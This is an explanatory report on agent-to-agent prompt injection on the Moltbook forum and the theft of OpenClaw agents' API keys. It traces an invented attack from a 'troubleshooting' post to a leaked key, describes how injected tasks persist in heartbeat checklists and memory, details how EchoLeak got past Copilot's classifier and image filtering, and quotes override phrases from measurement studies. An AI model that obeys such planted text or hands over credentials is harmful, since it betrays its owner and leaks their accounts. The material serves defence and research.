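# Prompt injection between AI agents on shared networks, and the theft of API keys

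## What agents, API keys and prompt injection are

Prompt injection between AI agents is an attack in which one agent reads text written by another, such as a forum post, comment or private message, and follows an instruction in it against its owner's wishes. Some of these instructions are to hand over credentials, meaning the passwords, tokens and keys that give an agent access to its owner's accounts. The attack drew wide attention in early 2026, when thousands of people connected personal agents running on the OpenClaw software to Moltbook, an internet forum where agents post and people watch.

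Accounts of such attacks can easily conflate four events: an attacker posts an instruction that asks for a key, an agent complies, a key ends up where strangers can read it, and a thief uses the key. Each of the first three can happen without the next. A key can also leak without injection, for instance from a badly configured database.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, decide and act without a person approving each step.

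The loop starts with an ordinary program, the harness, which assembles the model's context, meaning all the text the model uses to produce its next output. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, notes from earlier sessions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as fetching a certain web page. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer.

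Suppose an owner asks for a summary of the day's posts on a forum. The model first outputs a call to fetch the posts. The harness fetches them and adds them to the context after the owner's request. The model then computes P(next token | all earlier tokens), where a token is a word or a piece of one, so its next output depends on both the owner's request and the strangers' posts.

Developers try to keep the two apart. They mark where each part of the context came from, and they train models to give more weight to the owner's words than to a fetched page. But training only makes a model more likely to favor the owner's words. Auth0, a company that sells login software, describes a model's instruction-following as "probabilistic, not a hard enforcement boundary".

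Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed fragments of database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data is never interpreted as a command. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data. Training a model to ignore every instruction in fetched material wouldn't help much either, because owners want their agents to follow some of those instructions, such as the steps in a setup guide or a colleague's comments on a draft.

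### API keys and where agents keep them

An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service as the key's owner, often at the owner's expense. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) A program attaches the key to each request, and the service uses it to look up the account and check what that account may do before carrying out the request. If the service checks nothing else, as in the simplest arrangement, a copied key works as well as the original from any machine until the owner notices the theft and cancels the key.

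What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the service. With a key to a company that sells access to language models, the thief can send requests that the owner pays for. A key to a mail or storage account gives access to the data in it. A forum key lets the thief impersonate its owner. Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that when Moltbook left its database open in early 2026, an attacker could have posed as a popular agent, taken users' data and rewritten posts.

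An agent that works unattended needs access to its keys, which can be stored in several places. One is environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes a common case in which the owner keeps keys in a file that the command line loads at startup. An agent launched from that command line inherits the keys, and so does any program the agent starts, even if the agent never reads them itself.

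Keys are also stored in configuration files. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a plaintext key remains readable to the agent if it is in the main configuration file, the stored login profiles, the environment file or the generated lists of models. NemoClaw, an agent product from the chip maker NVIDIA, also stores credentials as plain text and relies on file permissions to protect them, according to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026). These permissions keep out other accounts on the machine, but not programs running under the owner's account.

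Keys can also be in an agent's memory (the notes it keeps between sessions) and in its context. A key enters the context when the agent opens a file that contains it, or when someone has written it into the agent's instructions. A common response is to tell the model not to reveal the key, but Auth0 calls this unreliable because a well-made injection can get around it.

OpenClaw can protect model providers' keys more securely. It can give the code that calls the model a meaningless placeholder and swap in the real key only as the request leaves the program. Owners have to set this up, and keys left in ordinary environment variables stay in plain text. A protected store can also keep a key's value out of the conversation, but the *Secrets* page of OpenClaw's documentation says this does not prevent misuse of services the agent is allowed to use. For example, an agent can send a harmful message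 through its owner's mail account without seeing the password.

Agents are good at finding keys, even when nobody is attacking them. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message it could not read. It converted the audio to another format, found an OpenAI API key, and used it to transcribe the recording through OpenAI's service. Willison rightly presents this as an example of the value people get from such agents, but a thief could use the same kind of search to steal keys.

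### Direct and indirect injection, and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text written so that a model treats it as an instruction, against the wishes of the person the model works for. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in an email, web page or post that the model will read while doing a task. The part of the text that contains the attacker's instruction is called the payload.

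Apache Magpie's guide gives an example of indirect prompt injection. A project receives reports of security flaws from strangers, and an agent helps to process them. One report politely asks for the contents of the file that holds the project's cloud credentials, supposedly as background. An unprotected agent complies. The guide also lists a failure with no attacker, in which an owner asks for help setting up a login and the agent opens a password file to save a step. In both cases the key ends up in the agent's context, so finding a key there is not by itself evidence of an attack.

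Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions under which indirect injection leads to theft. As Nolan describes them, the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to deliver the instruction, or no way to get the secret out. Even the ability to post a public comment counts as communicating with the outside world.

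Willison noted in January 2026 that some people were buying a separate small computer to run OpenClaw, to keep the agent from wrecking their main machine. They then connected the agent to their private email, which left the trifecta intact. A separate computer limits the damage an agent can do to files and software, but valuable things are often in online accounts, and the agent holds the keys to those wherever it runs.

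The trifecta is a test only for data theft, and an injection can do other harm. If an agent is allowed to make payments, for example, an attacker can have it send money without any secret leaving the machine.

### OpenClaw

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after the AI company Anthropic complained that the name was too close to its trademark, and OpenClaw three days later. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. OpenClaw is free and runs on the owner's own machine. The owner talks to it through a messaging service such as Telegram or Signal, and it relies on an outside model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, for its reasoning.

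*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau study of Moltbook, divides the software into a gateway, skills and a heartbeat. The gateway is the harness, which manages the connections and runs the tools. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do a task. The instructions go into the model's context, and any code runs with the agent's permissions, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out in its analysis of OpenClaw. Installing a stranger's skill therefore means trusting both the instructions and any code that comes with them.

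The heartbeat is the timed routine that makes the agent wake, fetch new material and act on it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the original design, in which the routine ran every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each time, the agent worked through a checklist in a file that it or its owner could edit. It did this in the main session, the same ongoing conversation in which the owner talks to the agent. Material fetched during a heartbeat can therefore end up in the same context as the owner's private information.

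OpenClaw has since turned these checks into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. The software no longer reads the old checklist file while running, though an upgrade can carry the file's contents over into a job's notes. The default job still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation. The notes still go into the model's prompt, and the documentation warns owners not to keep secrets there.

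Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with easier installation. Its sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, stays off unless the owner turns it on. In September the security firm Trail of Bits finished an audit of the software. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the developers have fixed all those they could act on. Such fixes remove flaws in the program but don't make the model any better at telling data from instructions.

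### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, had an AI assistant write the code for Moltbook and launched it on 28 January 2026. Meta bought it on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the team into its Superintelligence Labs division. The forum looks much like Reddit. Agents have profiles and followers, publish posts in topic groups called submolts, comment in threads, vote, and exchange private messages. By early March there were 5,400 submolts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4% of posts were in one of them, m/general. They attributed this partly to automated cryptocurrency spam and partly to the forum's own instructions, whose example posts all used m/general.

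An owner enrols an agent by sending it a link to a skill, a file on Moltbook's website, and asking it to read and follow the file. The agent sends a registration request, and Moltbook replies with an API key and a link for the owner. According to a copy of the skill in the directory Playbooks, the agent should preferably save the key in a configuration file, but can also keep it in its memory or in an environment variable. The owner opens the link, confirms an email address and publishes a post on X to show that the agent is theirs.

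The copy in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, also contains a prominent warning never to send the key to any other web domain. The warning is sensible, but it is just more text in the model's context, and it works only if the model gives it more weight than a later post with the opposite instruction. It also covers only the Moltbook key, while the owner's other keys, which may be worth far more, are on the same machine.

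The skill then has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat. At launch, the agent was to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server every four hours or more and follow its instructions; on 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes. Willison immediately saw the danger that if the site's owner turned dishonest, or someone broke into the site, every connected agent would fetch malicious instructions on its next visit. An agent's owner who installs the skill has agreed to take instructions from Moltbook, but not from whoever writes the posts, which also reach the agent as text from Moltbook's website.

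Zerhoudi and colleagues studied how closely agents follow such a file by comparing archived versions with what agents did before and after each change. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file and added a line against posting merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The drop fits the researchers' conclusion that agents carry out the steps of a checklist and ignore general advice. Another of their examples is weaker, because the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% when upvoting became an explicit instruction. They had four days of data after the rewrite and no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

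Moltbook reserves posting for agents, but people can post through the same interface. In February 2026 it began giving posters a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person, but anyone can pass by giving the puzzle to a model. A person may therefore have written a post that appears under an agent's name. An injection that reaches an agent through such a post counts as agent-to-agent injection, whoever wrote it.

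For the same reason, the number of agents on Moltbook depends heavily on what one counts. Fortune (2026) reported that the site listed more than 1.6 million registered agents by 5 February, but that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes. In the latest available figures, from 6 June 2026, Moltbook reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7%) were human-verified.

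Verification is fairly easy to pass. Among the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, 71.1% of the X accounts behind the agents had a default picture and no description. Nearly every account had just one agent, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz's figure of 17,000 owners unless most of the early registrations were accounts that were never active. Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October). That count is far closer to the verified total than to the registered one, which also suggests that most registered agents were inactive.

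## How one agent's text can take another agent's key, and how this differs from injection by email

A post on a shared network can let a stranger steal an owner's key only if several events happen in sequence. In an invented example, Ana runs OpenClaw on her laptop and has enrolled her agent on Moltbook. The agent can read her email, and the key it uses to pay for a language model is in a plain settings file. The attacker has never heard of Ana and would take anyone's key.

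### From a post to a stolen key

The attacker begins with a post that looks like a troubleshooting tip, warning that agents with an outdated configuration will soon lose access and offering help to any agent that replies with the contents of its settings file. To publish it, the attacker needs an account whose owner has completed Moltbook's verification. In a public log on ChatBotKit, a platform for building agents, Moltbook rejected every vote, post and follow attempted by an agent without this verification, but let it read the feed. The check therefore makes an attack slightly harder but doesn't protect agents that read the feed, since they take in strangers' posts from their first visit.

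Ana's agent then has to fetch the post, which its heartbeat does while she is busy. During the visit in the ChatBotKit log, the agent downloaded Moltbook's latest instructions, read its Moltbook credentials from a file and went through 25 posts from the "hot" feed. If Ana's agent reads about as many, it will miss any post that ranks lower, so the attacker needs votes or good timing. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moltbook sorts posts by popularity or age and lets moderators pin them. Agents vote through the same interface they use to post, so an attacker with several accounts can supply the early votes.

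The harness adds the fetched posts to the context. It might label them as untrusted or shorten them, and the payload has to remain readable afterward. OpenClaw's default settings help the attacker. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software sends the heartbeat prompt to the model as a user message in the main session. To the model, this looks like a request from Ana to work through her checklist, and the checklist led to the post. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, describes the feed as an "unauthenticated control plane", a channel through which strangers can steer other people's machines without proving who they are.

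For the attack to continue, the model has to treat the tip as a task. Whether it does depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the context. Many models would ignore the post or warn Ana about it.

An agent that follows the attacker's instructions can give away a key only if it can open the settings file and the file contains a working key. If Ana had set up OpenClaw's placeholder arrangement, which keeps the real key out of the agent's reach, the attacker would get only a useless string.

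Finally, the agent has to use a tool call to send the key off the machine. It could post the key in a reply to the thread, or request a web page whose address includes the key. Replying is normal behavior for an agent. The engagement guide in Glama's *Moltbook*, a page in a directory of agent tools, recommends that agents upvote and comment on funny posts and welcome newcomers. The harness sends the reply unless Ana has required approval for each comment. She may not notice for some time, because OpenClaw's chat history leaves out heartbeat prompts and routine acknowledgements, although the stored transcript can still contain them.

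The attacker then has to use the key before Ana cancels it, and only something like an invoice or a usage log would show that the attacker had done so.

### Publishing a key, sending it away, or using it for the attacker

If Ana's agent publishes the key in a comment, anyone who can read the thread can copy it, including thieves who had nothing to do with the original post. The comment is also public evidence, so Ana or a researcher can find it.

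Moltbook's warning to agents is weak protection against revealing their keys in comments. The copy of the skill on the website Implexa forbids agents from sending their Moltbook key to any domain except Moltbook's own, and limits its use to requests to Moltbook's API. But agents also post comments through that API, so an agent that put its key in a comment would follow the letter of the rule while showing the key to everyone. A capable model would probably infer that the key should stay secret, but a persuasive post could use this loophole to get an agent to reveal it.

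If the agent sends the key to the attacker's server instead, only the attacker gets it. The thread may show nothing unusual, so Ana would have to check her agent's transcript or her network logs to find the theft. This route breaks the rule in the skill. It also requires the agent to contact an unfamiliar address, which a firewall can block, whereas a comment on Moltbook goes to an address the owner has deliberately allowed.

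The agent can also keep the key and use it on the attacker's behalf, which a search for leaked keys would miss. It might send an email in Ana's name or make a payment. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites early injections on the forum that could push agents into upvoting posts, following accounts or making requests to other services.

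Irregular compares such an agent to a hijacked deputy, because it acts with authority that its owner gave it. The company broadens Willison's trifecta to cover any agent that has authority over something valuable, takes in text that an attacker can influence, and can act on the outside world. Ana's agent meets these conditions if it can spend her money, even if it cannot read any secrets.

Even a vote or a follow has some value to the attacker, because votes raise a post in the feed and put the next payload in front of more agents. Cancelling a stolen key locks the thief out, but if an agent has been misusing the key, cancelling it only interrupts the misuse. The agent may start again with the new key if the instruction is still in its files.

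### How an instruction outlives the post

Suppose Moltbook deletes the attacker's post an hour after Ana's agent reads it. The text may still be in the agent's current conversation, and may also be in files the agent will read tomorrow.

Irregular's analysis focuses on HEARTBEAT.md, the editable checklist behind OpenClaw's original heartbeat. An attacker could use a post to persuade the agent to add a task to it, such as regularly visiting a certain thread. At the next heartbeat, the agent would find the task among its owner's instructions, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Irregular adds that checklist items are usually short, which leaves little room for a warning about their source. The attacker would need to succeed only once, because the agent would then repeat the task at each scheduled heartbeat.

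The notes that have since replaced the file are open to the same attack, because during a heartbeat the agent can completely overwrite them for all later heartbeats. The documentation recommends a tiny checklist but allows up to 256 kilobytes. The default prompt now tells the model to follow these notes and not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats. This helps if the payload is only in the conversation, but not if it has reached the notes. Owners can start every heartbeat in a fresh session without past conversation, but this option is off by default, and even in a fresh session the software adds the notes to the prompt.

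A stranger's text can also survive in an agent's long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a private replica of Moltbook with five OpenClaw agents, which had different personalities but all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a heartbeat, each agent read a post containing false information, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw or a citation of an invented paper. The other accounts in the thread agreed with the post. After the agent had done unrelated tasks, the researchers, playing its owner, asked it to save what it had learned. They then opened a new session and asked a question that the false information was relevant to.

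The agents saved the false information to memory more often when the request to save was more explicit. They never saved it without a request, but did so in 27% of runs after a casual suggestion to jot down anything interesting, 64% after an instruction to save everything important, and 91% after a request to review the whole session and save useful findings. After that last request, they gave a misleading answer in the new session 76% of the time, or 42% if they could search the web.

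The experiment shows that text from a forum can pass into an agent's memory during routine use without a record of where it came from. It does not show how often an agent would save an instruction to hand over a key, because the posts contained false claims and no commands. A model might refuse to store something so suspicious. Owners who never ask for anything to be saved may also be at risk. Zhang and colleagues note that, depending on the settings, OpenClaw automatically selects what to keep when a conversation grows too long.

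An attack is also harder to trace when the agent stores the injected text and acts on it later. An owner who sees a strange payment on Friday has little reason to look through what the agent read on Monday. Tran mentions accounts of such delayed injections on Moltbook.

### EchoLeak, an attack by email

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. They named the attack EchoLeak. They reported it to Microsoft and published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' own account.

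The attacker sends an email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch injections before they reached the model, but the researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning an AI or an assistant. Ravia points out that such a message is inherently hard to recognise as an attack, since real emails are full of instructions to their readers.

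The recipient doesn't have to open the email, but Copilot has to retrieve it. Copilot looks for material related to whatever the employee asks, so it would rarely retrieve an email on one narrow subject. The researchers wrote a long email with sections disguised as guides to many common workplace subjects, such as taking leave, and repeated the instructions in each. When the employee asked about one of these subjects, Copilot placed the attacker's email in the model's context next to the company's own documents.

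The instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it into the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, which sends the full address, including the secret, to the server at that address. To prevent this, Microsoft's Copilot removed links and images that led outside the company, and the page could load images only from approved sites. The researchers found a way of writing the image that Copilot failed to remove, and an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on to their server. The email also instructed Copilot never to refer to it, so that Copilot wouldn't name it as a source.

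Ravia describes the flaw as a "scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history, any file it had retrieved, or an API key in an old email. But EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers.

"Zero-click" in Ravia's title means that the employee doesn't have to click on anything, but they still have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Ana doesn't have to ask her agent anything, because its heartbeat requests new posts automatically.

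### Email and a shared network compared

The table sets EchoLeak beside the invented attack on Ana.

| | EchoLeak | A post on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the victim? | Anyone with the victim's email address | Anyone with posting rights, without knowing who the victim is |
| How many victims does one text reach? | One mailbox per copy of the email | Every agent that fetches the post |
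| Is reading automatic? | In part: the user must ask about a matching subject | Yes, at each heartbeat |
| Can the attacker answer and retry? | Can send more emails, but sees nothing unless data arrives | Yes, in the thread, after reading the agents' replies |
| Do ranking and votes amplify the text? | No, though covering many subjects makes retrieval likelier | Yes |
| Do victims pass it on? | Not in the demonstration | They can, by commenting or posting |
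| Who can be identified? | A sending address and mail servers, possibly false or hijacked | An account name, with an unknown agent or person behind it |
| Who can clean up? | Microsoft and the company's administrators | Moltbook can delete the post, but each owner must check their own agent |

The number of agents an injection reaches matters because each model rarely follows the injected instruction. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested 13 models on 100 of the real injections they had collected from the public web. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each injection, presented in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Closed commercial models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of runs. Small open models did so in 4.2% of runs, or 8% when they received the page as plain text.

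If n agents read a post and each complies with probability p, the expected number of compliant agents is n × p. At 0.6%, a post with 5,000 readers would succeed with about 30 of them. This figure is only an illustration, because the real injections were mostly pranks and notices to web crawlers, and a model may be more likely to write random numbers than to give away a key. A determined attacker could also improve the wording. The actual number could be far from the expected one, since agents that run on the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way, and a post might fail with nearly all of them or succeed with many at once.

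An attacker on Moltbook publishes the text once, and the victims' agents fetch it. An attacker using email can also reach thousands of people, but needs their addresses and has to get past each mail provider's filters.

The attacker can also learn from agents' public replies. If an agent refuses and explains why, the attacker can reword the request or answer the objection in the same thread. The EchoLeak attacker gets no such feedback, because a failed attempt looks the same as an email that Copilot never retrieved.

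It is hard to identify who wrote the text in both cases, but an email at least carries a record of the servers that handled it. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that nobody can verify whether an agent or a person wrote a post on Moltbook. While the site's database was open in early 2026, the apparent author of a post could also have been a victim.

The last row follows from where the software runs. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix it for everyone, whereas OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines. Deleting a malicious post protects agents that haven't read it yet, but Moltbook can't access the notes and memory of agents that already have.

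### Is this only ordinary injection with a new sender?

Injection by another agent works by the same mechanism as ordinary indirect injection. The model receives trusted and untrusted text together and follows the wrong part. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and the same description would fit the attack on Ana. The model can't identify who wrote a sentence, and a payload works equally well whether a person or an agent wrote it. Credential theft doesn't require an agent as the sender either. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which a single malicious calendar invitation caused Perplexity's Comet browser to disclose a user's saved passwords.

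Some of the contrast with EchoLeak also comes from differences between the assistants. Copilot could read documents and write answers, while OpenClaw can run commands and spend money. It is fairer to compare channels for OpenClaw alone, since an agent has the same powers whether it reads its owner's email or Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues do this by rating six sources that a heartbeat might check, including email, calendar invitations and social platforms. They judge social platforms to be the easiest to attack at scale and the hardest to watch, because the attacker doesn't have to target anyone and the owner is unlikely to read the feed. They rate the possible damage from email higher, as "critical" against "medium" for social platforms. These ratings are worst-case judgements about false information, not measurements. The damage from a stolen key depends on what the key gives access to,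 however the instruction arrived.

In most rows of the table, the important change is that the agent regularly reads a public feed. Those rows would be the same for a forum where people write the posts. Reddit, for example, has votes, rankings and replies, and an agent that checked it every 30 minutes would run many of the same risks.

One difference when there are agents on both sides is that a victim's output becomes another agent's input, as Tran emphasises. If Ana's agent repeats the troubleshooting tip in a comment, the tip appears to the next reader to have her endorsement. A payload can also tell the agent to repeat it, and laboratory experiments have tested such self-spreading prompts. An email assistant that can only answer its own user can't pass the payload on to other agents in this way.

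On a forum for people, somebody is likely to notice a comment that asks for passwords and report it. Moltbook is meant to be read by agents, and they are the targets of such a comment. People can watch the site, but an owner who uses a heartbeat has left the reading to their agent.

Injections are also harder to detect on agent networks. On an ordinary web page, a sentence addressed to an AI is out of place, so a filter can search for it. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the injections they collected were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, which is another warning sign. Models in their tests complied more often when they received plain text, without the page structure that showed the text was hidden. On Moltbook, every post addresses AI agents, many give advice on what to do, and the payload doesn't need to be hidden. A filter that flagged instructions to agents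 would flag much of the site's normal conversation. This difficulty is a better reason to treat agent networks separately than the identity of the sender, although no one has measured how much harder detection becomes.

A scan by ClawHub, OpenClaw's own registry, marks a copy of the Moltbook skill as suspicious, partly because the skill has the agent keep a key in a plain file and return to Moltbook on a schedule.

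### How common injection is outside agent networks

Injections are rare on the open web, and those aimed at secrets are much rarer. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Of these, 13 were aimed at data of any kind, and four, or roughly one in 3,800, were aimed at secrets. Most of the others were meant to disrupt AI systems, keep them from reusing content, expose bots or promote something.

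Only 1.4% of the injections came from user comments, and site operators had put most of the others on their own pages. The attack on Ana, by contrast, depends on strangers writing in a shared space. The snapshot also predates Moltbook by three months, and Common Crawl captures little content that requires a login.

Both of these features make the figures a poor guide to agent networks. Even for the web, the figures are a minimum, because the researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and then checked the matches. They would have missed injections in other languages or in unfamiliar wording, and probably also a page written like the EchoLeak email, with polite instructions to a human reader.

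Google's threat intelligence teams reported in April 2026 that malicious injections in Common Crawl had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They searched for common phrases, had the Gemini model classify the results and reviewed those by hand. Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very low base. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and they were crude. The example it showed was a website author's experiment.

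Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares these results with research by another security company, Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the reuse of the same templates on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. That inference is weak, because people copy pranks and anti-crawler notices from one another without any organisation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers. Forcepoint has more direct, though limited, evidence for theft, as its ten confirmed cases include attempts to steal API keys.

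Check Point Research measured malicious prompts among those that its security products inspect. In July 2026 it reported that detections of long malicious prompts had increased about fivefold between March and May and were approaching 1% of everything it observed in May, while detections of short ones had stayed broadly stable. Long prompts are more typical of agents that process web pages, documents and the output of other tools, so the company considers the pattern "consistent with" a rise in indirect injection. But the figure doesn't separate injections in documents from long prompts that users typed or pasted themselves, and a detection doesn't mean that any model complied.

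None of these measurements covers the feeds where agents read one another's posts. Google's researchers note that people have also found prompt injections on social media, but the researchers left those for a separate study.

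## Counts of injected posts and exposed keys on Moltbook

Several research groups have counted prompt injections on Moltbook and found them in about 0.1% to 10% of the content they examined. The results differ mainly because the groups counted different things with different tools. Three groups also searched for exposed keys. Only one tested what it found, and it could not confirm that any of the keys worked.

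### Counts of injected and malicious posts

Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Norwegian research institute Simula, published the first count in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* on 31 January, three days after the launch. They found instructions meant to manipulate the agents reading them in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%), and ready-made commands for Moltbook's API in 28 of 2,812 comments. The 2.6% figure comes from this report, though it is sometimes attributed to the security company Vectra AI.

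Riegler and Gautam's main examples do not involve stealing keys. One account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the 506 posts, 59 of them duplicates, and asked agents to upvote the post and follow another account. One quoted comment includes a command with a blank for the reader's own Moltbook key, but the command sends the key only to Moltbook. An agent that ran it would have followed the attacker's account without revealing the key to anyone. The closest figure to a count of attempted thefts is a table entry of 580 for phishing and data collection, which includes requests for credentials. Riegler and Gautam give no examples from this category, so some of the 580 could be harmless posts about logging in to a service.

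Their method appendix explains how they scored sentiment and spam, but not how they detected injections or how often the detector was wrong. They also call the manipulation techniques "effective", although they counted only posts and had no data on what readers did.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched Simula's published archive of posts for words that might prompt an agent to act, and found at least one in 18.4% of posts. This measure is much broader than a count of injected posts. The word list includes "use" and "should", so a post suggesting that agents should use shorter prompts would count. They did not try to detect harmful intent or find out whether any agent carried out an instruction. Their figure is useful mainly as a sign of how common instructions are on Moltbook.

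They also found that posts with such words drew a higher share of warnings in the replies, which they take as early evidence that agents regulate one another. But they identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". Long technical posts are more likely than short greetings both to contain "use" and to prompt discussion of risk, so the pattern could arise without agents reacting to the instruction.

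Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, ran two searches on the same archive up to 5 February. Their attack detector matched text patterns and flagged 15,915 items, of which it classed 3.7%, or about 590, as prompt injection. A separate scan for security leaks found 5,105 attempts at "agent manipulation", a category that includes phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and the word "override". The injection rate among the same posts and comments was therefore 0.1% by the first search and 1.1% by the second.

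The post they give as an example of prompt injection describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it, so it targets Moltbook's server rather than a model reading the post. They also classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, but an agent can agree in a comment without following the post's instructions. Zenity Labs came closer to measuring compliance by recording which agents followed links it had planted.

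According to Zhang, Mei and colleagues, attack posts averaged 309 points and normal posts averaged 51. The four highest-scoring attack posts account for much of that gap, with about 2.8 million points between them. Even if all 15,915 flagged items were posts, those four would have received more than half of the attack posts' points, so the typical attack post may have had no unusual reach.

*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a paper from a master's programme at the National College of Ireland, reports the highest rate. Keane's keyword search flagged 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments. In an earlier collection of 47,735 items, 65% of the flagged items tried to give an agent a new identity, with phrases such as "you are now", and 17% were marketing. Direct commands to carry out a task made up 168 items, or 0.35% of that collection. Keane's seven categories do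 not include credential theft.

Some of Keane's numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a rate of 18.85% for the earlier collection, but 4,209 injections in 47,735 items is 8.8%. The rate therefore rose slightly as the collection grew, whereas Keane reports a large fall and attributes it to one very active account. That account wrote 1,137 of the early injections, but its stated 3.1% share of the larger collection would be only about 430, which is impossible if the larger collection includes the earlier one.

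Keane also compares four platforms, counting the two Moltbook collections as separate platforms. The other two, Clawk and 4claw, had injection rates of 0.5% and 2.51%. Keane concludes that a platform's architecture is the main influence on how much injection it has, but three sites with different users are far too little evidence for that.

*When Agents Talk*, a later paper by the security company 10a Labs (2026), gives the best-checked count. A language model labelled each post as benign, toxic, manipulative or malicious, and a security specialist reviewed those flagged as malicious. These made up 1.48% of all posts. The category is still broad, since it includes financial scams, and its second-largest cluster was about 180 posts predicting the collapse of civilisation. 10a Labs describes credential theft as one type of malicious post but does not say how many such posts there were. One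 of its examples is a post telling agents to cast three upvotes, which would use an agent's key without stealing it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues defined "malicious" in the same words, which come from a five-level scale in *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and arrived at 7.2%. They started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled by hand. A model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar texts had similar numbers. For each label, they calculated 20 typical points, and they gave every other post or comment the label of the nearest point.

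This method needs little enough computation to label millions of items, but it labels them by their resemblance to typical points. It labelled 48% of items about economics as malicious, so it may have counted honest posts about tokens along with the scams. The malicious label also had as many typical points as the safe one, although malicious posts are much rarer, which probably raised the malicious count further.

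| Source | Sample | Dates (2026) | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts | 28–31 January | Not described | 506 injected posts (2.6%) |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Not stated | List of action words | 7,173 posts with such a word (18.4%) |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485 posts, 345,580 comments | 28 January–5 February | Text patterns | About 590 "prompt injections" (0.1%) or 5,105 "manipulation" matches (1.1%) |
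| Keane | 66,419 posts, 70,595 comments | From February | Keywords | 13,799 injections (10.07%) |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | 28 January–13 February | Language model, then a specialist | 3,378 malicious posts (1.48%) |
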